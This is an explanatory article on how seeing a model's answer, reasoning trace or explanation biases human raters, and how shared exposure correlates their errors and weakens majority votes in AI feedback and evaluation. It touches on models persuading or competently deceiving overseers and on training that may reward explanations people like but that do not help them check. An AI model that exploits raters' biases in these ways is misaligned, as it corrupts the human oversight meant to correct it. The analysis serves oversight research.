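# Combining human verdicts on AI outputs when raters have seen the model's explanation or draft

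## What do raters see before they judge an AI output, and why does it matter?

Companies that build AI models employ raters to judge what the models write. Raters check whether an answer is true, pick the better of two replies or score a piece of work, and developers use their verdicts to train and measure models. Raters often see more than the text they have to judge. Suppose five raters must check a model's answer about the year a treaty came into force. The model's own argument for the answer, a fluent account of the treaty's ratification, appears below it. All five read the argument and approve the answer. If each had looked up the year alone, their agreement would be strong evidence that it is right. But a single plausible error in the argument could have misled them all, in which case their agreement is little stronger evidence than one person's approval.

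In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five annotators read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and tag it with themes from a fixed list, such as vaccine hesitancy. When the annotators worked unaided, all five agreed on only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpts. When GPT-4's tags were already highlighted on the screen, the figure was 38%. The task is subjective, so the rise doesn't prove that the annotators made more mistakes, but it does show how far suggestions can move a whole panel in one direction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that agreement between annotators, which researchers often take as a sign of good data, can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same machine suggestions.

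### What developers do with the verdicts

The best-known use of verdicts in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model produces two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a rater would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its replies highly. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert also points out that the winning reply need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative on the screen. Evaluations often use the same kind of interface. On the public site Arena, for example, visitors compare replies from two models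 and choose one or declare a tie.

A survey paper with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the procedure as a statistical problem in which developers infer a hidden reward function from noisy human preferences. Random noise largely averages out over enough comparisons, but if most raters share a mistake, the reward model will learn it as though it were something people want.

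All of this assumes that raters can tell good outputs from bad, but on some tasks a machine already does this better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers with web search to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several of them reached 80.6%. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The crowdworkers still did better than the AI rater on items where its confidence was low, so it could not simply replace them.

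Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they do not want to rely on human overseers alone. Methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided are called scalable oversight (DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight"). One such method, described by Bridgers (2024) in *Scalable Oversight*, gives raters an assistant model that helps them spot flaws. But whatever the assistant shows raters can also mislead them.

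### What a rater may have seen

Every rater reads the output, but what else they see varies widely. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) covers much of this range in one experiment. High-school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they mostly could not solve themselves. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, or a summary of that trace, which is roughly what users of the leading commercial models see. Another group read a post-hoc explanation, a justification that a model writes after the answer. The last group read arguments for and against the answer.

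A post-hoc explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. In this experiment it could hardly have done so, because DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations afterwards. Participants still rated these explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual traces. A trace can also be a justification after the fact. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model has committed to an answer before it writes the first step of its trace.

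Other material bears more directly on the verdict, such as an assistant's critique of the output or a suggested verdict like "inaccurate", perhaps with a confidence figure. Jain and colleagues split their assistant's report into search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence, and showed different groups of raters different combinations. A judgement gives raters a conclusion that they would have to draw themselves from search results. Raters may also see an earlier rater's score. That score is the earlier rater's own, but the model may have influenced it if that rater had read the model's case.

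Debate and consultancy are formal protocols in which models present arguments to a rater, called the judge. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. This can succeed only if true arguments persuade the judge more reliably than false ones, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, see human biases as an important reason to doubt that they do. In consultancy, which researchers mostly use as a comparison for debate, a single model argues for one answer. Experimenters usually have it argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it is right only half the time.

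Exposure means that a rater has seen the model's answer, reasoning, explanation or suggested verdict before giving a verdict. The answer counts because in many tasks it amounts to a suggested verdict. For example, a radiologist who reads the AI's category for a scan before classifying it already knows the AI's conclusion. A rater asked to check a given sentence has to read it, but their verdict is still blind if they have seen neither the model's argument for the sentence nor its suggested verdict on it.

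It also matters whether raters form a judgement before they see the AI's advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers at a Chinese university to one of two groups. One group recorded their own response to a classroom scenario, then read an AI recommendation and gave a final response. The other group read the recommendation before responding. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a final response that matched the experts' key were 1.9 times as high in the group that judged first. When it was sound, Yan found no significant difference, although the study was not designed to rule one out. Those who judged first also had their own written answer to compare with the advice, so the result can't be attributed to timing alone. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop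 process* reports a similar pattern in a legal setting, where people's judgements were closer to the testimony when they made them before receiving incorrect AI support.

### Three biases and two kinds of misplaced reliance

Psychologists have several names for what can go wrong here, and writers on AI often run them together.

Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first value or suggestion one sees, whatever its source. In one version of the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators saw "suggested tags" with no mention of AI. Even so, the share of GPT-4's tags that at least three of the five annotators also chose rose from 40% to more than 80%. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and Mercep (2026) found that language models acting as judges also shifted their ratings towards an earlier score, even when it appeared only as background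 data in the prompt.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases.

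Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers put flaws into chains of reasoning and had people read them. The more a reader agreed with the model's verdict, the more they trusted the model and the less likely they were to notice the flaw. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since someone who misses a flaw has less reason to disagree.

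Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias can be separated by changing the situation. If raters believe that a suggestion came from a stranger rather than a machine, automation bias should disappear while anchoring remains. If a rater is already convinced that the model is wrong, confirmation bias will push that rater away from the model's answer. In ordinary rating work, though, all three tend to push raters toward the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues note that even well-trained judges may assume that a model is highly competent because they are being paid to evaluate it. A rater who starts from that assumption and then reads the model's argument has little reason to look for a mistake.

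These biases can cause over-reliance or under-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting the model's view when it is wrong, more often than raters would have erred alone, so measuring it requires knowing how raters do unaided. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time on the low-confidence items that the AI got wrong. A form of assistance counts as causing over-reliance if raters' accuracy with it falls significantly below that figure. Under-reliance means rejecting the model's view when it is right. On the items that the AI got right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements together were correct in 84 to 86% of cases, so they rejected good advice about 15% of the time.

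Many striking figures about automation bias instead compare accuracy when the AI's suggestion is right with accuracy when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The gap combines harm from bad suggestions with benefit from good ones, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributes. The trial with the Pakistani physicians has the same limitation.

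### The dilemma, and the search for better rules

Raters who don't see the model's explanation can't be swayed by it, but they may not know enough to judge the answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time, and those who also saw a one-sided explanation were right 58.3% of the time. Accuracy rose because the explanation made people more willing to accept answers in general. They accepted many more of the correct answers, but also 58.0% of the wrong ones, up from 54.2%. These differences are rough because each group had only 25 people.

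Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine*, that found a sharper version of the same trade-off. Nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians were misled much less, but they too deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgement should count most. It found that people who saw the model's outputs adopted its incorrect answers more often than not. Raters may therefore lack the knowledge to judge without seeing the model's output, but may simply repeat its answer if they do see it.

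*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers a model that knows more about a task than its raters do. The quality of its outputs is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. One or more raters state their preferences, with or without a confidence level and perhaps with help from weaker AI assistants, and developers train the model on the result. The institute calls finding a good procedure for this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which people with partial knowledge and their own interests still reach a good joint outcome. Raters will still have biases and limited attention, so the designer has to arrange their work to keep these from causing systematic error in the model.

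One of the institute's open questions about combining verdicts is whether to weight them by confidence, either by discounting a rater's less confident choices or by discounting raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Exposure complicates this because it can raise confidence without raising accuracy. The annotators in the tagging experiment felt surer of their work when they had suggestions, and Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched a model's answers online grew more confident in those answers even when they were wrong. A rule that favors confident raters could therefore give the most weight to those the model has misled.

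Another question is whether pooling many raters' verdicts improves alignment. Pooling works because different people's mistakes cancel out, and they cancel less when more of them come from the same source. The institute also asks whether raters should discuss an output before they rate it. In the treaty case, discussion would help if one of the five raters happened to know the right year and spoke up, but if all five had only the model's argument to go on, they would mostly repeat it to each other.

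## How does seeing the model's answer or reasoning change one rater's verdict?

When raters can read a model's argument for an answer, they usually accept the answer more often. The argument may help them recognise a right answer, or it may make the answer look better whether it is right or wrong. Concern about the second effect predates reasoning traces. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Si and colleagues gave a similar warning in the title of their 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*.

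Accuracy alone can't show whether seeing the model's output informed a rater or merely persuaded them. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves every answer without reading it is also right 90% of the time. Agreement with the model can't distinguish the two either, because both information and persuasion can raise it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compares two designs of AI decision aid, warns that accuracy and agreement can both hide a change in how much evidence people demand before they decide. In that study, subject expertise did not protect people from such a change.

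### Separating persuasion from information

Signal detection theory can measure discrimination and acceptance tendency separately. Suppose that each output gives the rater an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the rater accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Correct outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions made by correct and incorrect outputs overlap a lot. Discrimination (d') is the distance between the average impressions made by correct and incorrect outputs, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance tendency (c) is the position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

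Both can be calculated from H, the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts, and F, the share of incorrect outputs that the rater accepts.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A rater with a d' of 0 accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones. A rater with a negative c tends to accept outputs, and one with a positive c tends to reject them.

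In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a one-sided explanation accepted 74% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. The z-values are 0.64 and 0.20, so d' is 0.44 and c is −0.42. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% and 54.2%, which gives a d' of 0.16 and a c of −0.18. The explanation made people more willing to accept answers, and it also seems to have made them somewhat better at telling right from wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so greater willingness to accept could not have raised accuracy by itself.

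The formulas break down when a rater has judged only a few items. Someone who accepts all four correct answers they see has an H of 100%, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Researchers can also pool everyone's judgements, as in the calculation above, but this tends to understate discrimination if people have different thresholds.

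The best value of c depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. A neutral tendency works best when the two are about equally accurate. When the AI is more accurate, a person does better by accepting more of its advice, but when the person is more accurate, accepting more can make the result worse. A rise in acceptance therefore doesn't prove harm. Higher discrimination helps regardless of which is more accurate.

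### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only a two-sided explanation, which argues for and against the answer, really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates in their paper support only part of this conclusion. The last two columns of the table below apply the formulas to those rates.

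| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who read the trace accepted many more of the correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had only persuaded people, they would have accepted more wrong answers too. On these figures, trace readers became both readier to accept answers and better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Both changes raised acceptance of correct answers, but they cancelled out on wrong answers. Trace readers' d', which measures how well they told the two apart,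 was slightly higher than that of the group with two-sided explanations.

Two other statements in the paper don't fit its own tables. One is that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was 47.3% for the answer alone, 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided explanations, so it fell. The other is that only the two-sided format led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. Summaries of the trace did so too. (The paper also gives slightly different accuracy figures in different places. Its appendix has 53.1% for the answer alone and 58.0% for one-sided explanations, which match the acceptance rates, while its main text has 53.8% and 58.3%.)

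These results don't establish that traces are informative either. Each rate in the table is based on about 100 judgements. The difference in d' between the trace group and the answer-only group is 0.41, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9 if all the judgements are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person made eight judgements and half of the questions were the same for everyone. The two-sided group's advantage over the answer-only group, 0.38, is about as uncertain.

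The statistical tests in the paper's appendix compare each format with the two-sided one, so none of them directly compares a trace with the answer alone. Two differences in people's judgements reach the usual threshold for significance. Compared with people who saw a two-sided explanation, those who saw a one-sided explanation had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer, and those who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the odds of judging correctly. With twelve such comparisons, one false positive would not be surprising. People who saw traces had practically the same odds of judging correctly as people who saw two-sided explanations. The best-supported finding is therefore that a one-sided argument leads people to accept more wrong answers than a two-sided one does. The claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative" remains unproven, and the point estimates lean against it.

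Some of the two-sided format's effect may also come from making raters more cautious in general. In the paper's example, the AI has solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer only lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, none of which the AI had made. Such warnings could make a reader doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. Among people who said they knew the answer to a question at once, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw a two-sided explanation. Among those who could not solve the question, accuracy was higher with the two-sided explanation (56.7%) than with the answer alone (46.7%). These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that arguments may help raters less when they already know the subject.

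The ranking of formats also depends on how often the model is right. If people kept the acceptance rates in the table while judging a model with 90% accuracy, they would be right 71% of the time with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones, so the more persuasive format would produce more accurate verdicts. Both figures are far below the 90% someone would get by accepting every answer. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be good, but an experiment in which half the answers are wrong still can't show which format is best for a model that seldom errs.

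### Helpful explanations and accurate verdicts

Asking raters which explanations help them is a poor substitute for measuring their verdicts. The percentages Palod and colleagues report for readers of traces imply that participants accepted 55 of 62 correct answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones when they found the trace helpful. When they did not, they accepted 20 of 38 correct answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones.

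This group's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones therefore came mostly from traces that readers did not find helpful. A muddled trace may have made them suspect an error, whereas a clear one persuaded them almost regardless of whether the answer was correct. Participants rated helpfulness only after giving their verdict, so rejecting an answer may also have made them less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

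*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in an experiment where 50 participants checked both correct traces and traces with planted errors. The formats they preferred were not necessarily those that helped them verify the reasoning. Some preferred formats led to false alarms about correct traces, or to high trust and little willingness to check. Developers who choose an explanation format by asking users what they like could therefore get worse verdicts. Palod and colleagues suspect that training has already pushed models toward explanations that people like but that may not help them check the reasoning, since it rewards models for text that people find satisfying.

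### Gaps in the reasoning and a confident tone

A model's reasoning trace can reveal a mistake only if the reader notices where the reasoning fails. *Critical or Compliant?* measured how often people notice. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and moral verdict. The researchers left some traces intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or adding a detail that was not in the picture.

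Participants reported an error in 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the intact chains. A contradiction is visible on the page, whereas readers can notice a missing step only by thinking of what should be there. Some readers may have filled in an obvious step without effort, and it is debatable whether they overlooked anything important. Still, missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56 to 68% of it.

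AI checkers had the same weakness. Given the same general question as the human participants, the six models caught 30 to 68% of the omissions and did better on contradictions. In a separate test, an AI checker that received definitions of the three kinds of error found 79% of the omissions, up from 31%, with no more false alarms. When told specifically to look for missing premises, it found 90% but also reported errors in half of the intact chains.

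The experiment also gives better evidence on confirmation bias than the correlation between trust and missed flaws. The researchers varied whether the AI's verdict matched the benchmark's label, which strongly affected whether participants agreed with the verdict. When the verdict matched, participants reported errors in 4% of the intact chains and 55% of those with contradictions. When it didn't, they reported errors in 27% and 82%. A mismatch made them more likely to report errors in both sound and unsound reasoning, but the gap between the two hardly changed (51 points with a matching verdict and 55 without). For chains with missing steps, the gap was 27 points with a matching verdict and 21 without.

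This looks more like a change in people's threshold for calling reasoning bad than a loss of the ability to see flaws. They become readier to criticize the reasoning when they dislike its conclusion, and readier to let it pass when they like it. However, a reader who thinks a verdict is wrong might reasonably infer that the reasoning went wrong somewhere, even if every step looks fine. The benchmark's labels are also only a consensus about moral questions, so a "wrong" verdict here is not wrong in the way that a sum can be.

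The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "possibly" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning sounded hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust barely changed. The paper concludes that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less. But all three percentages are well below 58%, the average detection rate for the three kinds of flaw, so they appear to include the intact chains, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Confident wording may have made people miss more real flaws, or it may have made them less willing to report any flaw. The drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that at least some real flaws went unreported. Showing whether people also became worse at telling flawed chains from intact ones would require the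 false-alarm rate for each tone.

A flaw that raters miss does not lower their opinion of the system. Participants who reported the planted flaw gave the system an average trust score of 2.0 out of 7. Those who did not report it gave 3.1, close to the 3.2 that people gave after reading intact reasoning.

### Questioning the model

In the experiments described so far, people could only read what the model had written. A rater who can question the model might do better. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people and questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each participant got four questions, each with two possible answers. They first gave their own answer with a probability, then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such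 as restarting the conversation and asking again to see whether its answer changed.

Before talking with the model, participants were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time. The model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions, or 75%. Talking with it helped participants a lot, but copying its direct answers would have helped them more.

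Participants did pick up some signs of error. Their probabilities moved towards the model's original answer by enough to take someone from 50% to about 82% when that answer was right, and from 50% to about 69% when it was wrong. Of the 192 cases in which the original answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer in 72. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictory statements, or had put together the right answer from what they learned by questioning the model in different ways. Questioning would not reveal errors in this way if the model's wrong answers were consistent, or if it deceived people competently.

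These results correspond to a d' of roughly 0.6, about the same as the best groups in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Under signal detection theory, a rater with that d' who judges a model that is right 75% of the time can reach at most about 75.3% accuracy, and only by accepting nearly every output. Reaching 80% would require a d' of about 1.25. Raters who discriminate weakly lower accuracy when they often overrule a good model, even if they are somewhat more likely to overrule it when it is wrong.

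Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation began. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's original answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests, but it is consistent with the finding that people accept fewer wrong answers when they see two-sided explanations.

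People who had read both arguments nevertheless gave worse probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for those who had not. The Brier score measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that people without the arguments were more confident in the model, which improved their scores because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same confidence would have made their scores worse. Reading both arguments may therefore protect raters from accepting a wrong answer, but also make them needlessly unsure when the model is right.

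The study was partly a response to a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that careful questioning was part of the reason. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, they found that participants who got a question right had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who got it wrong (5.6). In the same team's replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

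If questioning had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations might have been associated with better answers. Recchia and colleagues think a simpler strategy probably contributed to the original success, in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy can make a person and a model more accurate together than either is alone, if each can answer questions the other can't. But it doesn't require people to judge the model's arguments, and its advantage shrinks as models become able to answer nearly every question their raters can.

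The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions could have caused both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the questioning helped. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, so deference does not obviously explain the gains there. But the original result is no longer clear evidence that people learned to catch a model's mistakes by talking to it.

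### Researching an answer after reading it

The people who questioned GPT-3.5 had no outside source to check it against. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants web access and much more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct.

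Participants ended with an accuracy of 74%, again no better than the model. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose further during the research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less then. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms these may come to trust the conclusion as well. In their Lojban example, a reader could verify the translations of all the other words in a sentence without learning anything about the one word that determined the answer.

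Another possible explanation is that the web is also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people would have drifted towards the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's answer. Distinguishing the two explanations requires people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and the study included only ten. Their average accuracy was 73%, so reading GPT-4's answer first gave the others no clear advantage over a web search alone. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled good researchers down and weak ones up, but ten people are far too few to show it.

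Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help. Those who received it were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others, and they moved just as much towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, for which the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let people stop early once they were sure. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have worked. The researchers caution that their null results apply to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

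Hiding a model's answer may not be enough to make a rater's verdict blind. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues point out that raters may be able to guess what a model would say, and that the guess could sway them much as the answer itself would. For example, an evaluator asked to find out whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values hardly needs to read the claim to know what it is. Hiding the answer does not help much in such a case, but hiding the model's argument still keeps the evaluator from reading a persuasive defence of it.

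## What is lost when several raters have all seen the same draft?

An AI draft can make every rater on a panel more accurate and still make the panel's majority vote less accurate. The vote corrects one rater's mistake only if most of the others avoid it, and raters who rely on the same draft tend to make mistakes on the same items. The panel's accuracy therefore depends on how often each rater is right and how often their mistakes coincide.

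### Why separate mistakes cancel

Suppose the treaty in the opening example came into force in 1912, and two raters guess 1900 and 1920. They are off by 12 and 8 years, but their average, 1910, is off by only 2. Both then read a draft that gives the year as 1910, and they move most of the way towards it, to 1908 and 1912. One rater is now right and the other is off by 4, but their average is still 1910.

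The diversity prediction theorem describes what happened:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

Before the raters saw the draft, the error of their average was individual error minus disagreement, or 104 − 100 = 4. Afterwards it was 8 − 4 = 4. The draft reduced individual error and disagreement by the same amount, so their average was no more accurate.

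In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found this pattern when people influenced each other. They had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for accurate ones. On some questions, they saw the other students' estimates, or the average, between rounds. Their estimates then converged and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the range of estimates than before.

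Social influence doesn't always have this effect. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the result depends on the combination of how centralized the influence is and how people's initial estimates are distributed. When every rater reads the same draft, influence is about as centralized as it can be.

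The correlation between raters' errors, ρ, measures how far their mistakes coincide. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If n raters have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation, then:

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each rater adds their own variance to the variance of the average, and each pair of raters adds an amount proportional to ρ. When ρ is 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which approaches zero as the panel grows, but when ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ², however many raters there are.

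The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are worth about 2.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 3.3. The ceiling is 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Five of them would have been worth almost 2. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of similar accuracy. The models hadn't seen a common draft, so their shared errors must have had another source, such as similar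 training data. Having each model reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Human annotators did better. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the study treated the label chosen by most of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people made would count as the right answer. This probably makes human errors look more independent than they are.

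### The jury theorem and its condition

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is about votes rather than averages. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the modern form. If voters choose independently between two answers and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the panel grows. If independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three raters, 83.7% with five, 90.1% with nine and about 98% with 25.

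Independence here means that, for someone who already knows the right answer, learning how one rater voted gives no further clue to how another will vote. Good independent raters still agree often, because they are all responding to the same truth.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how easily jurors' votes can fail to be independent given the truth. If we know that a defendant is guilty and then learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, we will infer that the evidence in court was misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably acquit too. Dietrich and List therefore assume only that votes are independent given the evidence. They prove that, as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A larger jury is better at judging which verdict the evidence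 supports, but it can't find out whether the evidence is misleading.

This describes the treaty example when all five raters have only the model's argument to go on. If such arguments support the right year 80% of the time, no number of raters can do better than 80% by reading them. (Several judges who hear the same debate have a similar problem.)

Most raters also know something themselves. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and their competence are fundamentally in tension. Exposure illustrates this, since seeing the same draft can make raters both better informed and less independent. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, model this trade-off simply. Each person first forms an answer and then sees the AI's. With some fixed probability they copy the AI, and otherwise they keep their own answer. The panel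 then votes.

### Five raters and one draft

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five raters, working alone, would each get it right 70% of the time. The AI's draft is right 80% of the time. A rater who sees the draft copies its answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise keeps their own.

The accuracy of one exposed rater is:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

Exposure therefore raises individual accuracy from 70% to 76%. The panel's accuracy depends on whether the draft is right, because the same draft affects every rater. Each rater is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 when the draft is right, but only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 when it is wrong, because those who copy it are then wrong too.

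Once it is settled whether the draft is right, the five votes are independent, so the binomial formula gives the chance that at least three are correct. This is 98.6% when the draft is right and 13.8% when it is wrong. Overall, the majority's accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.986 + 0.2 × 0.138 = 0.816

Five blind raters reach 83.7%, so exposure lowers the panel's accuracy by about two points even though it raises each member's by six. Five *independent* raters who were each right 76% of the time would reach 90.7%. The gain in individual accuracy therefore adds seven points to the panel's accuracy, and the shared errors take away nine.

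With the same numbers, the errors of two exposed raters have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.0576, and each has a variance of 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, so their correlation is 0.32. The five exposed raters are therefore worth about 2.2 independent raters.

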